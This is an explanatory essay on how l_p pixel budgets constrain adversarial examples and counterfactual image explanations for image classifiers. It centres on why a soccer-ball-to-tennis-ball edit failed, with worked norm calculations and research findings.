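# Why a pixel-bounded edit can fail to turn one object into another

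## What a pixel budget is and what it is supposed to guarantee

A pixel budget limits how much an edit may change the stored numbers, or pixel values, of a digital image. Researchers use such limits to study image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Some look for edits that change the classifier's answer but are too small to change what the picture shows. Others try to turn the pictured object into a different one, to see which features the classifier relies on. Both groups use the same kind of limit, which measures only how much the pixel values change, not whether the picture still shows the same object.

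### Measuring an edit

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, one each for its red, green and blue channels, so an image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these by 255, so that 0 means none of a colour and 1 means the most the format can hold. A change of 8/255, which is common in the literature, is eight steps on the file's scale, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

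The size of an edit is the distance between the old list and the new one. The usual measures are the l_p norms, which raise the absolute change in each channel to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The biggest changes dominate more as p increases, and for p = infinity the norm is the largest single change. Suppose an image has three pixels, and therefore nine channels. An edit raises the first pixel's red by 0.4, lowers the second pixel's green by 0.2, raises the third pixel's blue by 0.1 and leaves the other six channels unchanged.

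| Norm | Calculation | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.70 |
| l_1.5 | (0.4^1.5 + 0.2^1.5 + 0.1^1.5)^(2/3) | 0.52 |
| l_2 | square root of (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01) | 0.46 |
| l_infinity | largest of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.40 |

The l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l_1.5 norm is a compromise between the l_1 and l_2 norms. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for editing photographs. The four figures are close together on nine channels but far apart on a full-size image, so a budget figure is meaningless without its norm. For example, an edit that moves all 150,528 channels by 8/255 has an l_infinity norm of 0.031, an l_2 norm of about 12.2, an l_1.5 norm of about 89 and an l_1 norm of about 4,700.

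The pixel budget, written epsilon, is the largest norm an edit may have. All the images within that distance of the original form the budget ball. Under l_2 it is an ordinary ball in 150,528 dimensions. Under l_infinity it is a cube, because each channel may change by up to epsilon independently. The distance is always measured from the original image, which is easy to get wrong in code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced one attack's success to a program that measured each round's 8/255 from the previous round's output, so the edits could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds.

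Every value must also stay between 0 and 1, because numbers outside that range are not colours. This removes any part of the ball that lies outside the range. A channel at 0.99 can fall by 8/255 but rise by only 0.01. In a saturated pixel, where all three channels are at 0 or 1 (as in pure black or pure white), each channel can move in only one direction.

### Adversarial examples and robust classifiers

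An adversarial example is a slightly edited image that a classifier gets wrong although people would label it as before. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) require that an "oracle", standing for a person, still assign the edited image to its original class without any doubt. They then assume that the budget is too small for a real change of class. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) omits the oracle and defines an adversarial example as any image within the budget for which the classifier's answer differs from the original's correct label.

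Zhao's version is the one a computer can check. It is sound only if every image in the ball keeps its human label, the class people assign to it. The budget is supposed to guarantee this, but the norm itself does not. Zhao concedes that neither l_2 nor l_infinity models human perception perfectly, but defends them as explicit rules that can be handled mathematically.

Small edits can have large effects because an image has so many channels. Zhao explains this with a linear score, in which the classifier multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every channel by epsilon in the harmful direction shifts the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights average 0.001 in absolute value, moving each channel of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 shifts the score by about 4.7. Real networks are close enough to linear over short distances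 for attacks built on this idea to work.

Ordinary classifiers have almost no defence against pixel-bounded attacks. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained one that correctly labelled 91.67% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to zero under attack at 8/255.

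The usual remedy is adversarial training, which produces a robust classifier. For each training image, the program first searches the budget ball for the edit that most increases the classifier's error. It repeatedly nudges every channel a small step in the direction that increases the error, then pulls back any channel that has left the ball. Then it adjusts the classifier's weights so that the edited image also gets the original label. Even the most robust of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) falls from 93.6% accuracy on unedited images to 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unedited images, so robustness also lowers accuracy somewhat.

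### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an automated decision to come out another way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), using the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been approved on £45,000. For an image classifier, the explanation is a counterfactual image, an edited version of the original that shows what would have to change for the classifier to output a chosen target class. If the edit from "cougar" to "cheetah" puts spots on the coat, the classifier evidently responds to spots.

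To make a counterfactual image by pixel search, a researcher chooses a norm and a budget, which limit how far the image can move from the original. A program then searches the images within that limit, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, for the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target class. An attacker trying to force that wrong answer would run the same calculation. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial edit "a counterfactual by a different name". They also required a counterfactual to come from a "possible world". The calculation doesn't impose this condition, and adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

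Whether the search produces noise or a meaningful change depends on the classifier. With an ordinary classifier, the easiest way to reach a high probability is to add fine noise, so the search does that. Augustin and colleagues show a case in which confidence in the target class rose sharply although the picture gained only high-frequency speckle. Adversarial training makes such noise ineffective, so the search has to add something that resembles the target class. Boreiko and colleagues ran the same search on one ordinary and two robust versions of the same type of network, and only the robust versions produced meaningful changes.

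The argument has a gap, though, because robustness within a small budget does not guarantee that the classifier still follows real features at a larger one. The robust classifier that Boreiko and colleagues used for most of their work labels photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and scenes. It was right on 57.5% of unedited images, on 44.6% under attack at an l_2 budget of 2, and on 40.1% at an l_1.5 budget of 12.5. The counterfactual images used an l_2 budget of 12 and an l_1.5 budget of 50, which are six and four times as large. People have to judge whether the classifier still follows real features at those budgets by looking at the images. Eighteen machine learning researchers did so and found meaningful features of the target class in 63.1% of their ratings of the l_1.5 images.

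Many newer methods instead rely on diffusion models for realism, as *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes. These models learn to generate realistic images by removing noise. But the result then depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier. Boreiko and colleagues worked directly with pixels to show the classifier's behaviour without that influence.

### Opposite demands on one number

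Security researchers need a budget so small that no image within it shows a different object. Otherwise, they could count a classifier's correct answer as an error. Researchers who make explanations need a budget large enough that at least one image within it convincingly shows the target class. With a smaller budget the edit fails, as it did for a soccer ball whose black and white pixels were too far from tennis-ball yellow. A picture's class-change distance is the norm of the smallest edit that makes people assign it to another class. A security budget must stay below that distance, while an explanation budget must reach it and usually exceed it, because the edit has to produce one particular class rather than just any other class.

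An explanation budget can also be too large. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) ask for changes small enough to isolate the features behind a decision, yet large enough for a human examiner to notice and understand. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that the smallest distance is the right goal. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, they would rather make a large change to the mouth than slight changes to many unrelated pixels.

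The budgets in use are closer in size than these aims suggest. The ImageNet benchmark in Bunzel's comparison allows a change of up to 4/255 per channel under l_infinity. An edit that changes every channel by the full amount has an l_2 norm of about 6.1, half the 12 that Boreiko and colleagues allow for redrawing an object. The l_infinity limit keeps an attacker from concentrating that change in one part of the picture, but the total change is not tiny.

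### Noticing, losing the old label, gaining a new one

As an edit grows, people may notice that someone has altered the image, the original label may stop fitting, and a chosen new label may start to fit. Discussions of "imperceptible" edits tend to treat these three thresholds as one, although testing each requires asking human viewers a different question.

Redgrave and Czajka tested only whether people notice an edit. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds in five versions: one unedited and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants had to decide whether each image had been altered. They nearly always missed the smallest edits, caught most of those at 4/255 and recognised more than 80% of those at 8/255. The task made detection easier because the instructions included a sample edit at 8/255, so people knew what to look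 for. The study did not ask participants which bird they saw. A viewer can spot grain across a photograph of a sparrow and still see a sparrow, so the 80% figure is not evidence that an edit at 8/255 changes the object.

It is also not a fixed property of 8/255. In a user study with photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that accuracy was 60.8% at that budget and at chance at 4/255. The two studies differ in the subject of the picture, the pattern of the edit and the instructions, any of which could explain the gap.

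An edit can make the original label wrong without making any other label right. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes large edits designed to turn the object into colour noise while the classifier keeps its original answer. On CIFAR-10 images with an l_2 change of about 16, the attacked classifier was still right every time, while a second network, standing in for human viewers, was right 48.5% of the time. Random noise of the same l_2 norm reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%, so the size of a change doesn't determine how much of the object survives. Borji's evidence from people is thin, a pilot with five participants, but the questionnaire includes a "cannot tell" option. Without it, a viewer who sees only noise must still name an object, and the answer looks like a new label.

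In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) distinguished edits that only removed an image's original label from edits that also gave it a new one, using a pixel budget of 8/255. They started with the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which an attack had defeated their best classifier. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the edited versions. By their criteria, 727 images no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of those, roughly 280, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object. The panel had only four raters, three of them involved in the research, and the exact proportions could shift with a larger one. Still, the roughly 280 images show that an edit can change what people see before they notice it, since someone who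 sees a clear picture of the wrong animal and has never seen the original may have no reason to suspect an edit.

### Semantic distance

Questions about labels concern semantic distance, which is how much two images differ in what they depict. It has no agreed unit, and researchers use substitute measures.

The most direct test of whether two images have the same content is whether people give them the same label. This test doesn't measure how much the content differs, so turning a cat into a dog counts the same as turning it into a truck. The result also depends on which labels people can choose from. When Fort showed a lecture audience a house edited within 8/255, most of them called it a road, but they were choosing from a short list.

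Class hierarchies can measure how different two classes are. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a tree of kinds, and the number of steps between two classes serves as their distance. Boreiko and colleagues used its groupings to pick plausible targets, for instance turning a fig into a strawberry, a pineapple or a pomegranate, all of them edible fruit. Because the distance is defined between classes, every picture of a fig is equally far from every picture of a pineapple. The distance also does not depend on appearance, so a soccer ball and a tennis ball are close together in the tree whatever their colours.

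A program can use learned features to compare two individual images by feeding both through a trained network and measuring how much the network's internal responses differ. LPIPS, a common measure of this type, weights those responses to match people's judgements of similarity. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. According to its documentation, a low value indicates little measured distortion but does not prove that people cannot see the edit. A high value does not prove that the content changed either, because heavy noise over an unchanged object also raises it.

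## The failed change from soccer ball to tennis ball

Boreiko and colleagues tried to edit a photograph of a soccer ball to show a tennis ball, but the result did not look like one. They published it in a random selection of their ImageNet edits, which gives a fairer idea of ordinary results than hand-picked examples would. They attribute the failure to the ball's colours, which is plausible, although they report no experiment that separates colour from other possible causes.

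### The experiment

The classifier was a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image network. Its original developers had trained it against edits with an l_2 norm of up to 3. Boreiko and colleagues then trained it for three more passes through the data, against edits of up to 255 under l_1 and 4/255 under l_infinity.

The researchers chose each target class at random from the same group as the original class. To form the groups, they moved down the WordNet tree from the top and stopped at any branch that held between three and ten ImageNet classes. They wanted to avoid pairs so different that the edit would have to replace the entire picture. Soccer ball and tennis ball are in the same group.

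The search had to solve this problem:

maximise log p(tennis ball | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖₁.₅ ≤ ε and every channel of x between 0 and 1

Here x₀ is the original photograph, x is the edited one and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to "tennis ball". The logarithm makes the calculation easier and does not change which image scores highest. The formula does not require the edited photograph to look like a tennis ball or to stop looking like a soccer ball. The budget ε went up to 100, twice the 50 that Boreiko and colleagues normally used on ImageNet.

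Boreiko and colleagues conclude that a budget of 100 is too small to turn the soccer ball's pixels yellow, as a tennis ball would require. They explain this with the RGB cube, whose three axes are a pixel's red, green and blue values. Most of the soccer ball's pixels lie in or near the black and white corners. A white pixel would have to lose most of its blue, and a black one would have to gain a lot of red and green. Pure yellow is also a corner of the cube, and the obstacle is its distance from the other two, which a large number of pixels would have to cover.

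### Confidence without a tennis ball

Boreiko and colleagues report the classifier's confidence in the target class after calibration. To calibrate a network, they divided its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and chose the constant so that confidence on 20,000 photographs matched how often the network was right. This classifier's confidence had been too low, so its constant was 0.72, because dividing by a number below 1 raises the top probability.

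Successful edits typically reached a confidence of 97% or more. The soccer ball and one other image, which the caption does not identify, stayed below 80% even at the largest budget. The gap is clearer in odds, which are about 32 to 1 at 97% and 4 to 1 at 80%.

The 80% is only an upper limit, and the caption does not give the exact value. Above 50%, the classifier's answer would have been "tennis ball". The edit would then be valid under the definition in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), which requires only that the prediction change to the target. If people still saw only a soccer ball, the edit would also be an adversarial example. The same paper warns against trusting a counterfactual that changes the answer without showing which features would have to change.

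A classifier can assign a high probability to a class that the picture does not show because its probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes must add up to 1, and "none of these" is not an option. An edit that weakens the evidence for "soccer ball" and adds a little for "tennis ball" can shift a lot of probability from one to the other. The classifier was calibrated on ordinary photographs, so a confidence of, say, 70% on a heavily edited image does not mean a 70% chance that the image shows a tennis ball.

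Adversarial training does not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures. Augustin and colleagues (2020) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures that belonged to none of the classes they were trained on. An adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 55.8% in its top class. The average was 31.9% for a network that was also trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures. A soccer ball partly changed into a tennis ball may be unfamiliar in the same way.

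Boreiko and colleagues partly excuse the failure because the classifier was less confident when the edit was unconvincing, but low confidence does not reliably accompany such failures. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) ran the same pixel search on the same classifier with a budget of 150. Confidence in the target class averaged 94.5% over about 10,000 images. In a separate sample, 20 raters found meaningful features of the target class only 48.4% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of images, but they make it likely that many edits reach high confidence without convincing people.

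### Other edits that fell short

In the same random selection, Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a compass into a digital watch. The edit added digits that fitted well into the picture, but the object was still a compass. They say the budget was too small to change the whole subject. The edit still helps explain the classifier, because it shows that the classifier associates digits with digital watches.

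The search was also supposed to turn a flagpole in front of a lighthouse and the sea into a crutch, but it painted a ghostly crutch on top of the flagpole. Boreiko and colleagues explain that the scene had no reasonable place for a crutch. The soccer ball did not have this layout problem, since a tennis ball could have replaced it. A larger budget might make the crutch more solid, but it would still be out of place unless the search also repainted the background.

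The attempt to turn a paddle into a bearskin, the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, received the worst ratings in the user study. It failed under l_1, l_1.5 and l_2, and the researchers concluded that the target could not be reached within the limits on pixel change. The three norms favour different patterns of change, so the failure was probably not caused by the choice of norm. However, all three searches used the same classifier, so they could have failed because it had never learned what a bearskin looks like, rather than because the limits were too tight.

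Edits made with diffusion models can also fail. Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion method that had no fixed pixel budget, although it penalised distance from the original. It moved images by an average l_1.5 distance of 293, compared with 139 for the pixel search, but some edits still failed when the original was too unlike the target.

### Three possible causes

Boreiko and colleagues give three reasons a counterfactual image may not be meaningful. The budget may be too small to reach a more distant class, the classifier may not have learned the right features, or the edit may show spurious features, which often accompany an object in the training photographs but are not part of it. They argue that these limitations come from imperfect classifiers, not from the method. That is reasonable for the second and third reasons, but not for the first, because the researcher chooses the budget.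 Even a perfect classifier could not produce a tennis ball if no image within the budget showed one.

Boreiko and colleagues found their clearest spurious feature in edits aimed at "granny smith", a green apple. The edits kept adding marks that looked like text, although almost none of the training photographs of these apples contained ordinary text. The researchers suspected watermarks, inspected the 1,300 training images and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto.

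To test the idea, the researchers added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to test photographs. On one picture of a bell pepper, the watermark alone changed the robust classifier's label to "granny smith" with 65% confidence. They also measured the watermark's effect on three classifiers across the test set. Precision is the share of images the classifier labels "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of granny smith images that it labels correctly.

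| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Granny smith precision | Granny smith recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra images | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The fall in overall accuracy is weak evidence about apples, because the watermark's lines also resemble objects such as bows and safety pins. The fall in precision is stronger evidence. The percentages fit a test set with 30 photographs per class, or 30,000 in all. If so, the number of other pictures mistaken for granny smiths rose from 14 to 27 for the robust classifier, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet50 and from 3 to 13 for the EfficientNet. The effect is clear in all three but involves few pictures.

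Second, when the search started from a photograph of a coral reef, it produced a recognisable shark for the target "tiger shark" but a grid for "white shark". Many of the training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cages that protect divers, and the classifier had learned to associate the bars with the animal. Grids appeared often for "white shark" but not for "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". Similarly, some edits aimed at "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, added human fingers or faces.

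In the diffusion study, Augustin and colleagues found the cages again, and in some cases two other classifiers also produced them. The text marks for "granny smith" did not reappear with those two. The cages' reappearance with the other classifiers is not fully independent confirmation, because the method used the original robust classifier to guide their edits. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested the method on an untrained classifier with random weights and concluded that the robust classifier was supplying meaningful directions of its own. A cage in an edit for another classifier could therefore come from the robust one.

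### Telling the causes apart

A spurious feature is sometimes obvious, as when a grid appears instead of a shark. A budget that is too small is harder to distinguish from a classifier that has not learned the right features, because both can produce the same unconvincing picture. To find the cause, an observer has to change one part of the experiment at a time.

The simplest change is to raise the budget. A convincing tennis ball at 150 would show that 100 was too small, but another failure would leave the cause open. Augustin and colleagues tried budgets of 50, 75, 100 and 150 in turn until confidence passed 90%, and found that the large budgets often produced unrealistic images. An edit can therefore fail at a low budget because it cannot reach the target, and at a high one because the image becomes unrealistic.

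Another option is to keep the photograph and change the target. The coral reef photograph produced a shark for one target and a grid for the other, so it was evidently close enough to at least one kind of shark. For the soccer ball, an observer could try a golf ball or a volleyball as the target, since both are mostly white. If those edits worked and the tennis ball still failed, colour would be a more convincing explanation.

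One can also keep the target and change the starting image. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used the same robust classifier and started from plain grey, with every channel at 0.5. They split each class's score into components that capture variation among the class's training photographs. For each component, they searched within an l_2 budget of 30 for the image that raised it most. For "hummingbird", one of these images showed a bird feeder and no bird.

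Starting from a grey image would make a tennis ball easier to produce, because every colour channel can move equally far up or down and there are no black panels to remove. If a yellow ball appeared, the classifier would have learned the relevant features, and the soccer ball's colours would be the likely reason the original edit failed. A racket without a ball would suggest that the classifier had learned a spurious feature. An unrecognisable image would suggest that the classifier had not learned what a tennis ball looks like, though a poor search could also be the cause.

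A suspected spurious feature needs a further test to show that it can change the answer by itself. Boreiko and colleagues ran such a test on the watermark. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes a similar test, which adds suspect patterns from web searches to images of other classes. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Their robust classifier and three ordinary ones labelled pictures of empty bird feeders as hummingbirds. After two people checked the candidates, the team listed 322 spurious features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Such features are common enough that an observer should check for them before blaming the pixel budget for a failed edit.

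The causes can also overlap. Bender and colleagues show a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" if an edit darkens the hair, but also if it adds a beard. A search for the highest probability makes whichever change raises it more within the pixel limit. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that drawing bars was easier than drawing a white shark. A grid therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has learned nothing about white sharks, since it may recognize the animal but respond more strongly to a cage for the same amount of pixel change. The problem persists in newer methods. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, attribute unintended changes to methods that ignore such spurious correlations.

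Confining the edit to a chosen region, as *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) proposes, would block some of these routes, such as adding a cage elsewhere in the picture. It would not help with the soccer ball, because the pixels that need large changes are in the ball itself.

The soccer ball edit most likely failed because its pixel budget was too small. The colours are a visible obstacle, and nobody has reported a spurious feature in the edited picture. But without tests using a larger budget, a different target or a different starting image, the evidence does not rule out that the classifier had learned tennis balls poorly.

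### The limits of a failed search

A picture of a tennis ball may also exist within the budget without the search having found it. The problem is non-convex, so the probability can have many separate peaks, and a search that climbs step by step can stop on a low one. Boreiko and colleagues made five attempts of 75 steps each and kept the best result. Their search performed about as well as established alternatives, but those also climb step by step and could miss the same peaks. Security researchers have often discovered successful attacks that weaker searches had missed. In 2020, Augustin and colleagues noted that stronger or better adapted attacks had defeated most proposed defences against adversarial examples.

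Even a perfect search would only find the image that this classifier gives the highest tennis-ball score, and another image within the same budget might look more like a tennis ball to people. People can recognise a tennis ball in a black-and-white photograph by its fuzzy surface and curved seam, so the white panels might not have to turn yellow, but lightening the black ones enough would still be a large change. To prove the edit impossible, someone would have to show that every picture people accept as a tennis ball, yellow or not, is more than 100 away from the original under the l_1.5 norm.

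## What a change of colour costs under each norm

A rough estimate can show how far a budget of 100 falls short of repainting a soccer ball, but it cannot rule out other ways of drawing a tennis ball. The estimate below is an original calculation based on an assumed ball and colours, not on measurements of the photograph that Boreiko and colleagues used.

### Repainting the whole ball

Suppose the ball is about 179 pixels wide and covers half of a 224 by 224 image, or 25,088 pixels. It is 70% pure white and 30% pure black. The target colour is a tennis-ball yellow with red at 0.8, green at 0.9 and blue at 0.2.

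The l_1.5 norm is easier to work with before taking the final root, because each pixel then adds a fixed amount to the total. A budget of 100 allows a total of 100^1.5 = 1,000.

| Pixel | Change in red, green, blue | Cost before the root |
|---|---|---|
| White to yellow | 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.089 + 0.032 + 0.716 = 0.84 |
| Black to yellow | 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.716 + 0.854 + 0.089 = 1.66 |

The budget could therefore recolour about 1,200 white pixels or 600 black ones, out of the ball's 25,088. With the ball's 70:30 mix of white and black, it could recolour about 920, or 3.7% of the ball. Arranged in a disc, those pixels would make a tennis ball about 34 pixels wide.

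Repainting the whole ball gives a total of about 27,200 before taking the square root, and a norm of about 900. This is nine times the budget, and the norm stays over budget under other reasonable assumptions. If the ball covered only a tenth of the image, the norm would still be about 310. If the white were 0.9 and the black 0.1, as in a photograph with less contrast, the norm for a ball covering half the image would be about 760.

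The same ball would also need a far larger change than the budgets allow under the other norms. The table uses the budgets of 400 for l_1 and 12 for l_2 that Boreiko and colleagues normally used on ImageNet, and the 8/255 common in security research for l_infinity. For l_1.5, it gives both their normal budget of 50 and the budget of 100 at which the soccer ball edit failed.

| Norm | White pixel, before the root | Black pixel, before the root | Norm for the whole ball | Budget | Norm ÷ budget | Widest ball that fits |
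|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 33,600 | 400 | 84 | 20 pixels |
| l_1.5 | 0.84 | 1.66 | 900 | 50 | 18 | 20 pixels |
| l_1.5 | 0.84 | 1.66 | 900 | 100 | 9 | 34 pixels |
| l_2 | 0.69 | 1.49 | 153 | 12 | 13 | 14 pixels |
| l_infinity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 8/255 | 29 | none |

The ratios don't rank the norms, since researchers chose each budget separately. Unlike the other rows, the l_infinity row lists only the largest change to any channel, so turning one black pixel yellow gives the same value as turning a whole black ball yellow, and shrinking the ball doesn't lower it. A budget of 0.9 would permit the repainting, but it would also permit almost any other picture.

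### A thin coat of yellow

The search can change many pixels partway instead of finishing them one at a time. Under l_1.5, moving a pixel a quarter of the way to its new colour uses only an eighth as much of the budget as the full change, so a partial change can cover far more of the ball. If every pixel moved the same fraction of the way to yellow, a budget of 100 would allow about 11% of the change. White would become (0.98, 0.99, 0.91) and black would become (0.09, 0.10, 0.02). The result would be a soccer ball with slightly warmer whites and slightly lighter blacks.

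A better way to make the ball look yellow is to leave the black panels unchanged and lower only the blue channel of the white ones. The budget then allows a drop in blue of about 0.15 in each white pixel, from 1 to 0.85, which produces a cream tint. Lowering blue to 0.2 would require a budget of about 540, and the ball would still have its black panels.

A faint change spread across an image may be enough to change a classifier's answer, even if it would not persuade a person. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested l_1 attacks on a ResNet50 that labels ImageNet photographs. Without a limit on individual channels, the attack succeeded on 89.43% of images. With each channel's change also capped at 4/255, it still succeeded on 85.51%, and the median LPIPS distance fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049. The capped edits are far fainter than the cream tint, which changes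 the blue channel by about 38/255.

The classifier in the soccer ball experiment was harder to mislead this way, because its training included edits of up to 4/255 per channel. A cream tint could still have raised its confidence in "tennis ball", and the search would then have favoured it.

### Why black and white are expensive

If the soccer ball had been mid-grey, with every channel at 0.5, red, green and blue would have changed by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each pixel would contribute about 0.58 before the root, compared with an average of 1.08 for the black and white mixture. Repainting the whole ball would require a change of about 600 instead of 900.

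Mid-grey pixels can be repainted with a smaller edit than saturated ones, because a mid-grey channel never has to change by more than 0.5, while a channel at 0 or 1 may have to change by as much as 1. If the target values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repainting a large area of saturated pixels takes an edit with twice the norm of one that repaints the same area of mid-grey, in any l_p norm.

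But a mid-grey ball would still need a change six times the budget. Boreiko and colleagues' explanation, that the ball's pixels lie in the corners of the RGB cube, therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall. The rest comes from the size of the ball. Repainting half the image within a budget of 100 would require the channels to start within about 0.056 of their targets, or 14 steps on the file's scale, so the ball would have to be nearly the right yellow already.

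### Pushing whole datasets into the corners

Saturation also affects how well classifiers resist small edits. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made several versions of CIFAR-10 by pushing every channel towards 0 or 1. They replaced each value x with

½ + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/s) / 2

where s is the saturation level. At s = 2 the image stays as it was. A channel at 0.7 rises to 0.82 at level 4 and 0.90 at level 8. At an infinite level it becomes 1, and every pixel ends up in a corner of the RGB cube. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey instead.

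For each version, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, then tested both on images from that version.

| Saturation level | Ordinary network, unedited images | Robust network, unedited images | Robust network, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closer to grey) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
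| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Level 8 is the most useful comparison. The ordinary network lost less than two percentage points, so the pictures had kept nearly all the information it needed, while accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 78.1%. At the infinite level, the ordinary network lost almost 15 points, which Ding and colleagues attribute to saturation destroying information. The gain in robustness at that level is easy to explain, because an edit of 8/255 cannot move a channel from 0 or 1 past the halfway point. A classifier could therefore undo the attack by rounding every value.

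Bunzel's figures show that training methods have improved since 2019. But the comparison between saturation levels still holds for the method Ding and colleagues used, because they kept the training procedure and budget the same.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They smoothed the digits, which replaced sharp edges with intermediate greys. At an l_infinity budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack was 98.1% for pure black and white digits, 95.1% for the originals and 83.1% for the most heavily smoothed ones. Models trained in the ordinary way were at least 98.5% accurate on every version.

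One possible explanation is that saturation moves the classes further apart. To measure this, Ding and colleagues averaged each image's l_2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images from other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of those results within each class. On CIFAR-10, this distance increased each time saturation was raised, and accuracy under attack generally increased too. In the soccer ball calculation, full saturation would also increase the repainting distance, from about 900 to 1,020, because it would move the assumed yellow to (1, 1, 0) while leaving black and white unchanged.

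However, the distance between classes cannot fully explain how well a trained classifier resists attack. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original digits and the pure black and white digits until the distance between classes in each set was 7.12, the same as in a smoothed set. Accuracy under attack was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for the black and white ones.

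Ding and colleagues also tested whether saturation helps by limiting the edits available to the attacker. A saturated channel can change in only one direction, which shrinks the volume of permitted edits to a 3,072-channel CIFAR-10 image by a factor of nearly 2^3,000. When they restored the lost volume by letting the attacker leave the 0-to-1 range, accuracy under attack fell only slightly, from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated images and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the originals.

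The limits on pixel values did not block the soccer ball edit either. The assumed yellow lies inside those limits, so white pixels can reach it by darkening and black pixels by brightening.

These experiments test classifiers under small attacks, so they do not measure the smallest edit that would change what a person sees. They measure distances between existing photographs, which also differ in background, pose and lighting. But they show that a fixed budget of 8/255 tests classifiers differently on different pictures of the same things. Ding and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they changed only the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, as a camera's exposure setting might.

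### What the eye makes of the same change

An l_p norm treats equal changes in red, green and blue as equal, but people do not see them that way. In the calculation above, the blue channel accounts for about 86% of the measured change when a white pixel turns yellow, yet blue contributes the least to brightness. On the display calibrated for the experiments in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026), full green had a luminance of 80.0 candelas per square metre, full red 22.9 and full blue 8.3. Lowering blue from 1 to 0.2 on a white area of that screen would remove nearly all the blue light but only about 7% of the total luminance. The change from white to yellow is still obvious because of its hue.

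In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added random noise of up to 15 steps to the green channel of a plain green patch, and identical noise to the blue channel of another copy. The two edits have the same size under every l_p norm, but only the noise in the green channel is visible.

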